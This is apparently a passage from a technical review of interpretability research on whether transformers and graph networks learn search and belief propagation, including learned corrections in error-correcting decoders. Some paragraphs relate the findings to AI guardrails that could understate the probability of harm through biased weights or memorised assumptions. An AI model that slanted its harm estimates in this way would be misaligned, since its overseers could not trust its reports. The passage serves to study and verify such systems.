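This is good evidence that the network merges paths, but weaker evidence that it does nothing else. The analysis discarded any attention operation that was neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or the goal, so a heuristic made of other operations could run alongside path merging without lowering the count. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics on some problems. The merges were often smaller than they could have been, which helps explain why a network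 trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

### Larger graphs

Path merging became much harder to learn as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell to almost zero for the largest graphs. At a fixed size of 31 nodes, networks with more parameters did not reliably need less training. Letting the network write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up, made the task easier to learn, but the networks still had difficulty with larger graphs.

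Saparov and colleagues suggest that standard training will not give transformers robust search abilities, even if the models are simply made larger, but they accept that much larger models might still learn to search. Their experiments can't settle this, since most of the networks were tiny and learned only graph search. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, have since proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search and apply it to new graphs, though this again depends on suitably chosen training examples. They also proved that a transformer with $k \geq 3$ layers can look ahead $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps during such a search, which is 2 steps for three layers and 33 for eight. This second result is about what a network can represent, not what it learns in training.

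### Shortcuts that accuracy does not reveal

Some graphs don't require a search. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained transformers on pairs of nodes from a single graph, without showing them its edges. In a grid whose edges point only right and up, one node leads to another exactly when the second is neither further left nor further down. A network that learns each node's coordinates can therefore compare them instead of searching, and on a grid this shortcut is always right. The transformers did well on such grids, especially those with few dimensions, but struggled on graphs made of many separate chains, where no such simple comparison works.

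Other researchers have tried to make shortcuts useless. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes pairs of problems about whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. The problems in each pair have opposite answers but nearly identical surface statistics, such as the number of rules. A network that learns the right rule may still keep the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports that the rule and the shortcut compete for the same parameters in small one-layer transformers, whereas a two-layer network can keep the shortcut in its first layer and put the rule in its second.

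*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) reports a shortcut that the researchers' tests did not detect. They trained a graph neural network, whose architecture passes messages between neighbouring nodes, to calculate each node's distance from a source and to decide whether the source can reach it. The training graphs had at most six nodes. On hundreds of test graphs with up to 200 nodes, the network decided reachability with 100% accuracy.

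The circuit they extracted used 11 of the network's 18,432 connections. On its own it got 98.3% of the reachability answers right, and without it the network got 82.0%, the same as calling every node reachable. But the circuit did not search for reachable nodes separately. It took the network's internal value for the distance, $x$, and computed

$$2.6463 - 0.2927x.$$

A positive result means "reachable", so the rule amounts to checking whether $x$ is below about 9. This works because nodes that the source cannot reach keep the very large placeholder distance they start with. The formula also suggests that if the edges on the way to a reachable node were long enough, $x$ would exceed 9 and the network would wrongly classify the node as unreachable. None of the test graphs had exposed this failure.

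## Inference networks that come close to exact message passing

Unlike a network that only has to decide whether two nodes are connected, an inference network has to output probabilities. It can pick the most likely answer but give it a badly wrong probability. Researchers measure how close these networks come to exact inference on small artificial tasks where a known algorithm gives the exact probabilities.

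### Trees with part of the structure missing

Garnier-Brun and colleagues generated their data from a tree. It starts with one of four symbols, the root. The root produces a pair of symbols, with probabilities from a fixed table, and each of these produces another pair in the same way. Four rounds produce a row of 16 symbols, and the network receives only this row. In one task it predicts the root, and in another it predicts a hidden symbol in the row. A tree has no loops, so belief propagation gives the exact probabilities for both tasks.

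During training, the networks were given only the symbol that had been there, not these probabilities, but they still learned to give nearly the same probabilities as belief propagation. On familiar data, successful training should produce this match whatever method the network uses, because the training loss is lowest when the probabilities are right. The match stayed fairly close, with more scatter, on rows of symbols chosen completely at random. This result is more informative because such rows look very different from the ones a tree normally produces.

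The most revealing test used truncated trees, in which the researchers drew all the symbols at one level independently of each other, given the root, and let the tree grow normally below that level. A cut at the second level leaves four symbols that are related only through the root, and each grows into a block of four. Each cut has a matching version of belief propagation that leaves out the relationships the cut removed. On complete trees, this truncated version doesn't use all the useful evidence, so it identifies the root less accurately than is possible.

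Networks trained on truncated trees matched the truncated algorithm's reduced accuracy on complete trees, whichever level the researchers had cut. Training could not have rewarded this match directly, because it included no complete trees. A different method that also suited truncated trees would probably have had a different error rate on complete ones. The networks' probabilities for the root also stayed close to the truncated algorithm's on random rows. Equal accuracy alone does not prove that the networks and the algorithm made the same mistakes.

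Early in training, networks trained on complete trees made predictions closest to the truncated version that relates each symbol only to the root. Later, their predictions were closest to versions that also account for larger and larger blocks. Researchers can therefore use the algorithm to predict the errors of an undertrained network of this kind.

### Same answers, different steps

Two procedures can give the same probabilities through different intermediate results, so Garnier-Brun and colleagues also looked inside the networks that fill in hidden symbols. These networks had four layers, one for each level of the tree. On complete trees, the attention patterns followed the tree, combining neighbouring symbols first and larger blocks later. On truncated trees, attention formed blocks about as large as those the cut had left intact.

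Probes gave similar results. A probe reading the activity at a single symbol could identify that symbol's ancestors up to about the same level as the layer it was reading, and it did worse on higher ancestors. If the probes, which were small neural networks, had worked out the ancestors by themselves, they should have done equally well on every layer.

This fits a network that works up the tree one level at a time. It is less certain that the network follows the rest of the algorithm. Textbook belief propagation sends messages up to the root and back down to the hidden symbol, which takes about twice as many steps as the network has layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues proved that four layers can be enough by designing a transformer that prepares the downward messages on the way up and stores extra numbers for each symbol. They do not claim that the trained networks work exactly this way.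 In the root task, networks with three layers also did about as well as those with four, so a network does not need a separate layer for each level to get the right answers.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, found that training can produce either of two procedures for the same function. They trained transformers with eight layers to predict the next symbol in sentences from similar trees. The sentences came from two artificial languages that share the upper levels of the tree but have different symbols and rules lower down. For a tree with four levels, belief propagation takes seven steps. Let $u_0$ to $u_3$ be the messages from the upward pass. The downward pass computes

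$$d_3 = f_3(u_3), \quad d_2 = f_2(d_3, u_2), \quad d_1 = f_1(d_2, u_1), \quad d_0 = f_0(d_1, u_0),$$

where $d_0$ contains the probabilities for the next symbol. If every tree has the same shape, a network can substitute each of these equations into the next and compute $d_0 = F(u_0, u_1, u_2, u_3)$ in a single step. This shortcut takes five steps in total and gives exactly the same probabilities.

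To tell the procedures apart, Doshi and colleagues looked for the layer where the network's representations of a sentence and its translation were most alike. The seven-step procedure reaches the tree's shared upper levels midway through the network, while the shortcut reaches them just before the end. Networks trained on unmixed sentences matched the shortcut. Networks matched the seven-step procedure when each block of a training sentence had a 10% chance of appearing in the other language. At lower rates of mixing, the result also depended on the amount of training data.

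A researcher who expected downward messages would not find any in a network that uses the shortcut, and might record the last layer as an unexplained patch even though the network's answers are exact.

In the networks trained on mixed sentences, a linear formula could predict each step's messages from the layer where they should appear. The fit was better when Doshi and colleagues assumed that a message fades by half in each layer after its use than when they assumed that it disappears at once, as in the textbook algorithm. Old messages linger because layers add to the residual stream, so a message stays there until something cancels it. A linear fit cannot show whether the network uses the messages it contains, but it is more specific evidence than a match between outputs.

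### Adding corrections instead of updating beliefs

A transformer's design can also force larger departures from exact inference. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied one such departure in single-layer transformers. Their data came from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at every step. This process had three states and three symbols, and each state usually favoured a different symbol.

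Bayes' rule tracks the hidden state recursively. If $r_{d-1}$ is the list of probabilities for the three states after $d-1$ symbols, and the next symbol is $z_d$, then

$$r_d = \frac{r_{d-1}\, T^{(z_d)}}{r_{d-1}\, T^{(z_d)}\, \mathbf{1}}.$$

The matrix $T^{(z)}$ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting $z$. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Each update depends on the previous result.

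A single attention layer cannot work this way because it processes all positions at once. It can only add up one contribution from each symbol so far, and each contribution depends on that symbol alone. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore proposed that attention computes

$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left[\Pr(S_d \mid Z_s = z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\right],$$

where $S_d$ is the current hidden state and $Z_s$ is the symbol at step $s$. The sum starts from the probabilities without any evidence and adds a separate correction for every symbol, as if that symbol were the only one.

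Suppose that each state persists with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It emits its own symbol 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. If the same symbol keeps appearing, the two formulas give these probabilities for its state:

| Times the symbol has appeared in a row | Exact probability | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
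| 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Very many | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The sum is too high because it counts each repeated symbol as new evidence, although the earlier symbols had already made that state likely. If each state emitted its own symbol 90% of the time, the sum would exceed 1 after two symbols, so it could not be a probability.

The proposal also specifies how quickly a symbol's influence should fade. A symbol from $n$ steps ago should count in proportion to $(1-3x)^n$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states. With $x = 0.15$, its influence falls to 0.55 of its original strength after one step and 0.30 after two. The attention weights in the trained network followed this curve closely and depended very little on which symbols had appeared.

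When $x$ is above one third, the process changes state so often that a symbol from the previous step is evidence that the process is not now in the state associated with that symbol. The factor $1-3x$ is then negative, so a symbol's influence should change sign with every step back. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head should not be enough. Networks with one head performed worse on such data. With two heads, the network learned the predicted solution, in which one head adds the positive corrections and the other adds the negative ones.

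The form of this departure from Bayes' rule therefore follows from the task and the architecture. If all of an inference network's patches could be explained this way, the network would be much less worrying than one with as many unexplained patches, because these explanations don't involve the effects of the network's answers.

But the sum of corrections is only an intermediate result, which the MLP reshapes into something very close to the exact beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues could describe this step only in general terms, as stretching some regions and compressing others, so the least understood part of the network is the part that makes its answers nearly exact. Their formula also fits best when a state emits its own symbol between 20% and 60% of the time, and gradually becomes less accurate outside that range.

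### An average multiplied by a count

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) explain more of the path to the final answer, though in much smaller networks and on a simpler task. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stood for a cause, which was either plus or minus. The other two stood for its effects, and each effect had the same sign as the cause with probability $p$. There were three families of symbols, with $p$ equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

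Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the cause as the sum of the log-odds from each effect. The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't. With $p = 0.8$, one plus effect makes a plus cause four times as likely as a minus cause, so the log-odds are $\lambda = \ln 4 = 1.39$. Two plus effects give $2\lambda$, which is 16 to 1, or 94%. One plus and one minus give log-odds of zero.

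Attention in these networks roughly averages the two symbols' vectors instead of adding their evidence. The average of two plus effects points the same way as one plus effect, so after this step the network has recorded the direction of the evidence but not its amount. It distinguishes only plus, minus and zero, while the exact answer needs five values, from $-2\lambda$ to $2\lambda$.

The amount comes from the last normalisation, which divides the vector by a measure of its size. Part of the vector records which of the three variables have already appeared. Measured from their common average, the vectors for the three variables add up to zero. The average of any two is therefore minus half of the third, so this part is about half as long after two symbols as after one. The part that holds the evidence keeps its length until the normalisation, which then makes it larger by dividing by a smaller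 total. In effect, the network multiplies an average by a count, which gives a sum.

Nobody would program Bayesian inference like this, and a researcher who looked only at the attention layer might conclude that the network ignores the second effect. It is still a way of adding log-odds, and Mohammadpour and Franke tested it by intervention. After a network had seen one effect, they changed its activity along the direction that holds the evidence. If later parts of the network use this direction as a belief about the cause, the prediction for the other effect should change too. Bayes' rule requires

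$$2P_{\text{effect}} - 1 = (2p - 1)(2P_{\text{cause}} - 1),$$

where both $P$s are probabilities of a plus. With $p = 0.8$, raising the cause to 80% should raise the other effect to 68%. The two predictions moved together almost exactly as this equation requires.

The mechanism was less accurate on combinations left out of training. For one family of symbols in each network, training never gave feedback on predictions of the cause after both effects. The networks still inferred the cause in the right direction, but their errors were mostly underconfidence. Their log-odds were below $2\lambda$ because the vector shrank only 67% as much as for the other families.

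### Close on familiar lengths, wrong on longer ones

Larger transformers can also match exact probabilities on tasks too varied to memorise. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained networks with about 2.7 million parameters on several such tasks. In one, a random code gives each of 20 symbols a different partner, and the network receives the pairs one at a time. After 16 pairs, four partners remain, and a perfect predictor gives each a probability of 25%. In another, the network has to predict the output of a hidden Markov model with five states. Each sequence comes from a new model, which the network receives at the start.

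The main measure was entropy, which is a prediction's uncertainty, measured in bits. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits. On average, the entropy of the network's predictions differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits in the code task and 0.000075 bits in the hidden Markov task.

Different predictions can have the same entropy, as a 90% chance of rain and a 90% chance of dry weather do. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full probabilities. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions assign to the same set of answers, averaged 0.027 for new symbols in the code task and 0.018 in the hidden Markov task. The networks were thus a few percentage points away from exact inference, a larger gap than the entropy comparison indicated. For the hidden Markov task, they also report a Kullback-Leibler divergence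 of 0.00011. By a standard inequality, the average distance could then be at most 0.0074, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 0.018.

Longer sequences are a harder test. Agarwal and colleagues trained on sequences of 20 steps and tested on up to 50. They also trained a second network with attention switched off in its top two layers. These were the average entropy errors, in bits:

| Steps | Complete network | No attention in the top two layers |
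|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

A prediction that gives all five symbols the same probability has an entropy of only 2.32 bits, so an error of 1.79 is very large. Yet the network looked nearly exact at 20 steps, and anyone who tested it only on sequences of the training length could have concluded that it had learned Bayesian updating.

The complete network's error grew smoothly, with no jump after step 20. Agarwal and colleagues take this as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works at any position. The smooth growth is evidence against a procedure that stops at step 20, but the error was more than 160 times larger at 30 steps than at 20, so the network probably learned an approximation that fits best at the lengths it was trained on. Another transformer of similar size, trained for their comparison of architectures, had an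 error of 0.049 bits on the same task.

In that comparison, Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running state and has no attention, did better than the transformer, with an error of 0.024 bits. Two very different mechanisms can therefore come close to the exact answer, so Agarwal and colleagues claim exact Bayesian inference only for the function that the transformer computes from input to output.

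### Exact inference with different assumptions

Exact probabilities also depend on the prior, the probabilities a predictor starts with before any evidence. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of $K$ Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had 10 states and its own table of next-state probabilities.

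A network has two good ways to predict the next state in a sequence. It can work out which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence and use that chain's transition table, which works on short sequences but fails on chains outside the set. Or it can count which states have followed the current one, which works for any chain but needs a longer sequence. Both methods are Bayesian inference, but the first assumes that only the $K$ training chains exist, while the second allows almost any transition table. Each also has a cruder version that uses only how often each state has appeared.

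Gibson and colleagues found networks that matched each of these four strategies, and traced a separate circuit for each. Counting what follows the current state relies on an induction head, the kind of head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever came after it. Recognising the chain relies on a different design:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

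The early parts of the network turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda$, and the second attention layer averages these vectors. The last MLP, $\psi$, combines the average $\varphi_n$ with the current state $s_n$ to produce the prediction $\hat{\pi}_n$. When the researchers replaced the average from one chain's sequence with the average from another chain's sequence, the network made predictions according to the second chain's table.

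The number of training chains largely determined which circuit formed. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised them. With more, they first learned to count, then switched to memorised tables if there were fewer than roughly 7,000 chains. At 94 chains, the result depended on the random starting weights. Among 64 networks that differed only in those weights, some soon formed an induction head and others had not after 50,000 training steps.

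Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between two circuits, in which the one that predicts better early on receives more of the training signal and holds back the other. When they slowed the induction head's learning, the threshold roughly doubled.

Two networks with the same design and training data can therefore treat an unfamiliar chain differently. One estimates the chain's probabilities from the sequence, while the other applies the table of a chain it memorised in training. This is a problem for a guardrail even if nothing in the network resembles a goal. A network could do Bayesian inference correctly and still underestimate the harm of an action because its memorised possibilities do not include the real situation.

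### A theorem that holds for all weights

All of these comparisons could have failed. In contrast, Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, argues that every transformer with sigmoid functions in its MLP layers already runs belief propagation, whatever its weights. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability, and the logit function does the reverse. If two independent reports give the probabilities $m_0$ and $m_1$ for something that was as likely as not beforehand, the combined probability is $\sigma(\mathrm{logit}(m_0) + \mathrm{logit}(m_1))$. A sigmoid MLP can compute the more general expression

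$$\sigma\big(w_0\,\mathrm{logit}(m_0) + w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(m_1) + b\big).$$

Coppola treats each token position as a node, the attention pattern as the edges, and the numbers $w_0$, $w_1$ and $b$ as factors. Each layer is then one round of weighted belief propagation on this graph.

Coppola proved the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean, so its correctness is not in doubt. But the graph is built from the network's own weights, so the two always match, and Coppola describes the proof as definitional. The theorem holds for a network with random weights as well as for a trained one, and it also holds for a network that slants its estimates. Suppose two reports each put the probability of harm at 80%. With $w_0 = w_1 = 1$ and $b = 0$, the combined estimate is 94%, and with $b = -0.5$ it is 91%. The second network understates the probability of harm, but by Coppola's definition it is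 still running belief propagation, on a graph with a slightly different factor.

Coppola replies that the result is not trivial, because nobody designed transformers for belief propagation, yet attention collects the messages, the residual stream holds them together, and the MLP combines them. This may help explain why transformers are good at inference. But a property that holds for all possible weights cannot distinguish one trained network from another, so it cannot support the claim that a particular network has no goals. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' comparison is informative because they fixed the tree and its probabilities in advance, and a network could have failed to match them. The theorem also covers only sigmoid networks, whereas theirs used ReLU instead.

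A second theorem in the same paper does distinguish between networks. If a sigmoid transformer gives the exact probabilities for every input on a graph specified beforehand, then $w_0$ and $w_1$ must be 1, $b$ must be 0, and attention must fetch the messages from the right neighbours. This would rule out the slanted network above. But trained networks have only been shown to approximate the exact probabilities, and only on the inputs that researchers have tried. Coppola trained a transformer with about 5,000 parameters on random graphs with two unknowns, and its average error on 2,000 new graphs was 0.00075. Coppola concludes that training finds the weights of belief propagation. However, the reported test compares probabilities, not weights, and the theorem does not bound how far the weights can be from the required values when the average error is 0.00075.

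## Learned corrections added to message passing

Researchers who study a transformer have to search its trained weights for belief propagation. Engineers have also built networks in which they program belief propagation themselves and train only a correction to it. The location of the algorithm in such a network is known, so any departure from it must be in the learned part. Unlike the approximations that attention forces on a transformer, most of these corrections exist to repair a weakness of belief propagation itself, which double-counts evidence in loops. How well researchers can explain a correction depends mainly on how much freedom it has.

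### The error in a loop of three

The triangle of towns, where only A has a report, shows what a correction has to do. With factors of 3 for matching weather and 1 for differing weather, a town that has combined its evidence into a ratio of $r$ to 1 for rain sends its neighbour the ratio

$$f(r) = \frac{3r + 1}{r + 3}.$$

A's report of 4 to 1 reaches B as $f(4)$ = 1.86, reaches C as 1.35 and returns to A as 1.16. The copy that travels the other way also returns as 1.16, so A's ratio after one lap is 4 × 1.16 × 1.16, or about 5.4. Further laps add less and less, and the ratio settles at 5.54, which gives the overconfident probability of 0.85.

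One remedy is to weaken every message by raising its ratio to a power $w$ below 1, which multiplies its log-odds by $w$. The table compares the results for two strengths of the tie between towns:

| Factor for matching weather | Town | Exact | Belief propagation | Weakened messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 ($w$ = 0.9) |
| 3 | B and C | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 ($w$ = 0.9) |
| 9 | A | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.87 ($w$ = 0.7) |
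| 9 | B and C | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.79 ($w$ = 0.7) |

Stronger ties make the overconfidence worse, so the weight has to be smaller. No single weight is right for every town. A should completely ignore its incoming messages, because they contain only its own report, while B and C have no evidence except the messages they receive.

For a single loop of yes-or-no variables, an exact correction exists. Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, showed that one lap multiplies a message by a fixed matrix. This matrix has two eigenvalues, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which are the factors by which it stretches the two directions that it does not turn. After many laps only the direction with the larger factor, $\lambda_1$, survives, so belief propagation's answer depends on that direction alone. The exact answer depends on both. If $b$ is the settled belief and $\rho =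 \lambda_2/\lambda_1$, the exact probability is

$$p = b - \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}(2b - 1).$$

A node can measure $\rho$ from its incoming messages alone, because the changes in those messages shrink by this factor on each lap of the loop. In the triangle with the stronger ties, $\rho$ is about 0.21, and the formula changes 0.96 to 0.80.

Beliefs inside such a loop are always on the correct side of 0.5. Weiss also found that a node outside the loop but connected to it can end up on the wrong side, because it receives some evidence that has been counted many times in the loop and some that has been counted only once.

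Loops can also cause underconfidence, as Bolt and van der Gaag (2006) pointed out in *Decisiveness in Loopy Propagation*. Suppose a mountain range between C and A makes their weather tend to differ, by a factor of 3. A's report then returns as evidence against itself, and belief propagation gives 0.75, while the correct value is still 0.80. Here $\rho$ is negative, so the same formula raises the estimate. A correction that always reduced confidence would be wrong for this loop.

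Graphs with many overlapping loops need a more elaborate correction. *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs* (Yang, Wang and Lan, 2026) derives one without training, by having each node take account of the loops in a larger neighbourhood. Larger neighbourhoods give better answers but need more computation. A trained correction needs less computation, but researchers then have to work out what it does.

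### Learned numbers with a known purpose

Circular belief propagation, the algorithm Bouttier and colleagues propose, keeps that price low. For yes-or-no variables it computes

$$B_i = \kappa_i\Big(\sum_{k \in N_i} M_{k \to i} + \gamma_i E_i\Big), \qquad M_{i \to j} = f(B_i - \alpha_{ij} M_{j \to i},\; \beta_{ij} J_{ij}).$$

Here $B_i$ is half the log-odds of node $i$, $E_i$ is its local evidence, $J_{ij}$ is the strength of its tie to $j$, and $f$ is the usual update for a message. Training sets the four Greek letters. If they all equal 1, the result is ordinary belief propagation. The factor $\kappa$ shrinks a belief that loops have amplified, and $\alpha$ determines how much of $j$'s message $i$ removes before sending one back. The other two rescale the ties and the local evidence.

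In the triangle with the weaker ties, setting $\kappa$ to 0.83 at A and leaving everything else at 1 gives 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B and C, correct to two decimal places. This setting works only when the evidence is a report from A, but training has to find one that works for all patterns of evidence.

Bouttier and colleagues tested the method on random graphs of nine nodes. Belief propagation did well when 20% of the possible edges were present, but at 30% and above its messages failed to converge on some graphs. The corrected algorithm's estimates stayed close to the exact probabilities even when every node was connected to every other.

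They also trained $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ without knowing any exact probabilities. They fed the algorithm pure noise and adjusted $\alpha$ until the information that $i$ sent to $j$ no longer correlated with what $j$ had sent to $i$. They adjusted $\kappa$ to counter the amplification of the local evidence. The results were somewhat less accurate, but the rule that sets each number makes its purpose clear, and few learned patches are so easy to explain. However, the numbers fit only one graph and would have to be retrained for another.

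### One weight for each message in a decoder

Engineers have the most experience with learned corrections in error-correcting codes. A sender adds extra bits to a message so that certain groups of bits each contain an even number of 1s. Noise distorts the bits on the way, and the receiver's decoder uses these rules, called parity checks, to work out the original message. The decoder's graph has a node for every bit and every check, with an edge between each check and each bit in its group.

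If two checks share the same two bits, the four nodes form the shortest loop such a graph can have. Message passing then sends each bit evidence about the other through both checks and counts that evidence twice.

Many decoders use a simplified form of belief propagation called min-sum. Each bit sends each of its checks its log-odds, based on the received signal and the messages from its other checks. The check sends back a number whose sign is the product of the signs of the other bits' messages and whose size is the smallest of their sizes. Suppose a check covers three bits, and the log-odds of being 0 are 2 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The first is probably 0 and the second is slightly more likely to be 1, so the third is probably 1, and the check sends it −0.5. Exact belief propagation would send −0.38.

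Min-sum therefore overstates the evidence even without loops, and much more so for large checks. If a check has ten other bits, each with log-odds of 2, min-sum computes a message of 2, while the exact value is 0.13.

A neural min-sum decoder multiplies each reply by a trainable weight $\alpha$:

$$\mu_{c \to v} = \alpha \,\min_{v' \neq v} |\mu_{v' \to c}| \,\prod_{v' \neq v} \mathrm{sign}(\mu_{v' \to c}).$$

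The weight belongs to the edge between the check and the bit whose message was smallest, and each round of messages can have its own set of weights. A weight of 1 gives ordinary min-sum, while a weight of 0.3 would shrink the reply of −0.5 to −0.15. Engineers introduced these trainable weights in 2016. They assumed the weights reduced the damage from loops, but had little evidence for this.

Ankireddy and Kim (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Min-Sum Decoders*, looked for evidence by training decoders for three codes, each 63 bits long. They used two channels, one with simple Gaussian noise and one that imitates a mobile signal arriving by several paths:

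| Message bits in the code | Short loops | Average weight, Gaussian noise | Average weight, several paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,122 | 0.263 | 0.313 |
| 36 | 5,909 | 0.299 | 0.351 |
| 57 | 1,800 | 0.399 | 0.571 |

Codes with more short loops had smaller weights on both channels. Within the 36-bit code, bits on more short loops also had smaller weights. The relation is looser than the paper's "inversely proportional". The first code has 5.6 times as many short loops as the last, but its average weight under Gaussian noise is only a third lower.

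This part of the evidence is correlational. The codes also differ in their number of parity checks (33, 27 and 6), and nobody varied the loops on their own. The weights might depend on another property of the graph that usually accompanies short loops.

### Loops, connections and noise

The learned weights may depend on the number of edges at each node. In *Neural-Network-Optimized Degree-Specific Weights for LDPC MinSum Decoding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that weights were smaller at checks and bits with more edges, and that they changed over the first few rounds. They tested this dependence by giving edges in a round the same weight if their checks had the same number of edges and so did their bits. For a 16,200-bit code from a broadcasting standard, this replaced about 480,000 weights per round with 13, and the decoder performed slightly better. Using a single weight for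 the whole round left more errors when the signal was strong.

This is better evidence than a correlation because the decoder still works after the replacement. As with the waves that replaced neurons in networks for modular addition, a short recipe generates the weights, but it doesn't explain why they depend on the number of edges. Large checks need smaller weights because min-sum overestimates their replies, and bits with many edges tend to be on more loops. Comparing codes whose nodes have the same numbers of edges but different numbers of short loops would help separate these explanations.

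Ankireddy and Kim have more direct evidence about loops. Double counting makes the messages arriving at a bit resemble each other, so they measured the correlation between pairs of incoming messages in the 36-bit code. At all 63 bits, the correlation was considerably lower with the learned weights than without them. The weights therefore have the expected effect on the messages, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the improvement in decoding comes from that effect. Multiplying a message by a constant leaves its correlation with other messages unchanged, so the reduction probably builds up over several rounds.

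The table also shows that the weights depend on the channel. A decoder trained on Gaussian noise still beat ordinary min-sum on the several-path channel, and a further 5% of training made it as good as one trained on that channel from the start. Ankireddy and Kim conclude that the weights contain one correction for loops and another for the channel. The channel correction needs more weights. With only two weights for the whole decoder, the loss was at most 0.3 decibels of signal strength under Gaussian noise but about 1.8 decibels on the several-path channel.

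They also tried to calculate good weights from a formula, assuming that the incoming messages were independent and that their sum followed a bell curve. On the several-path channel, the calculated weights differed noticeably from the learned ones and performed more than a decibel worse. This fits the idea that loops matter, since the formula ignores them, but the bell curve may also describe that channel poorly.

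The broad purpose of the weights is therefore fairly clear, but it is unclear why any particular weight has the value it does. For example, nobody has worked out how much of an average weight of 0.263 is due to loops, to min-sum's own overstatement or to the channel. *Adaptive Learned Belief Propagation for Decoding Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) still describes the weights' effect on short loops as something researchers believe.

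A positive weight, even an unexplained one, can change the strength of a message but not its sign. It scales evidence for 0 and for 1 equally, so it can't build in a preference for 1s. This would protect less against bias in a guardrail, where a small weight on a source that mostly reports danger would lower the estimates of harm. Researchers could still find such a weight by reading the list of weights, because each one applies to a known connection.

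Some decoders still use per-edge weights, such as the quantum-code decoders in *Neural Belief-Matching Decoding for Topological Quantum Error Correction Codes* (2026). The adaptive method from 2025 is more complex because it chooses the weights separately for each received word. It runs several decoders in parallel and uses the number of failed parity checks to find the best weights. To explain one of its answers, a researcher also has to explain why it chose those weights.

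### A neural network that edits the messages

Garcia Satorras and Welling (2021), in *Neural Enhanced Belief Propagation on Factor Graphs*, gave the correction far more freedom. After each round of belief propagation, a graph neural network reads all the messages, passes messages of its own for two rounds, and edits the originals. If $\tilde\mu$ is a message from belief propagation, the edited message is

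$$\mu = s\,\tilde\mu + u,$$

where the graph network supplies a positive number $s$ and a list $u$ with a positive entry for each possible value. Changing $s$ alone has no effect, because belief propagation rescales its messages anyway. If $u$ is zero, the algorithm is ordinary belief propagation, so the whole correction depends on $u$.

In the triangle, A's first message to B gives rain 0.65 and dry weather 0.35. With $s = 1$, adding 0.5 to both values and rescaling lowers rain to 0.575, which weakens the message just as a small weight would. Adding 0.5 only to the value for dry weather and rescaling lowers rain to 0.43, so the message now favours dry weather. The formula allows both edits, and the choice between them depends on what the graph network computes from messages across the graph. Reading the formula therefore can't rule out a slanted answer, though it largely can for a single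 positive weight.

This design makes the network easier to interpret because researchers can switch the correction off to recover exact textbook belief propagation, and can measure the size of $u$ on any input. Training also penalises large values of $u$, which keeps the network close to the algorithm. But the corrections could be small on average and still include a few large ones, and researchers cannot tell what a correction is for from its size alone.

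The learned corrections help when belief propagation relies on a wrong model. In a test on a 96-bit code, each bit had a 5% chance of receiving an extra burst of noise, which the standard decoder's model did not include. The hybrid made the fewest errors when there were bursts, and came close to the standard decoder when there were none.

A second experiment shows more clearly what the correction learned. Garcia Satorras and Welling used grids of 16 yes-or-no variables and added hidden influences that pushed every pair towards agreement. Belief propagation ran on the grid without these influences. The table gives the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact probabilities, an error measure that is zero for a perfect match. Damping, a standard remedy for loops, makes messages change more gradually.

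| Method | No hidden influences | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 0.0190 | 0.0711 | 0.2081 | 0.3121 |
| Belief propagation with damping | 0.0055 | 0.0519 | 0.1318 | 0.1961 |
| Hybrid | 0.0091 | 0.0509 | 0.1057 | 0.1697 |
| Graph network alone | 0.0141 | 0.0570 | 0.1170 | 0.1659 |

When the model was right, damping with one adjustable number beat the learned correction. The hybrid did better than damping once there were hidden influences to learn about, so it was probably doing more than correcting errors caused by loops. Its corrections seem to contain information about the world that is missing from the graph. This improves the answers, but it also means that researchers cannot judge the corrections by whether they bring belief propagation closer to the exact answer for the stated graph. Garcia Satorras and Welling measured the accuracy of the correction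 and did not investigate how it works.

### Networks that learn their own messages

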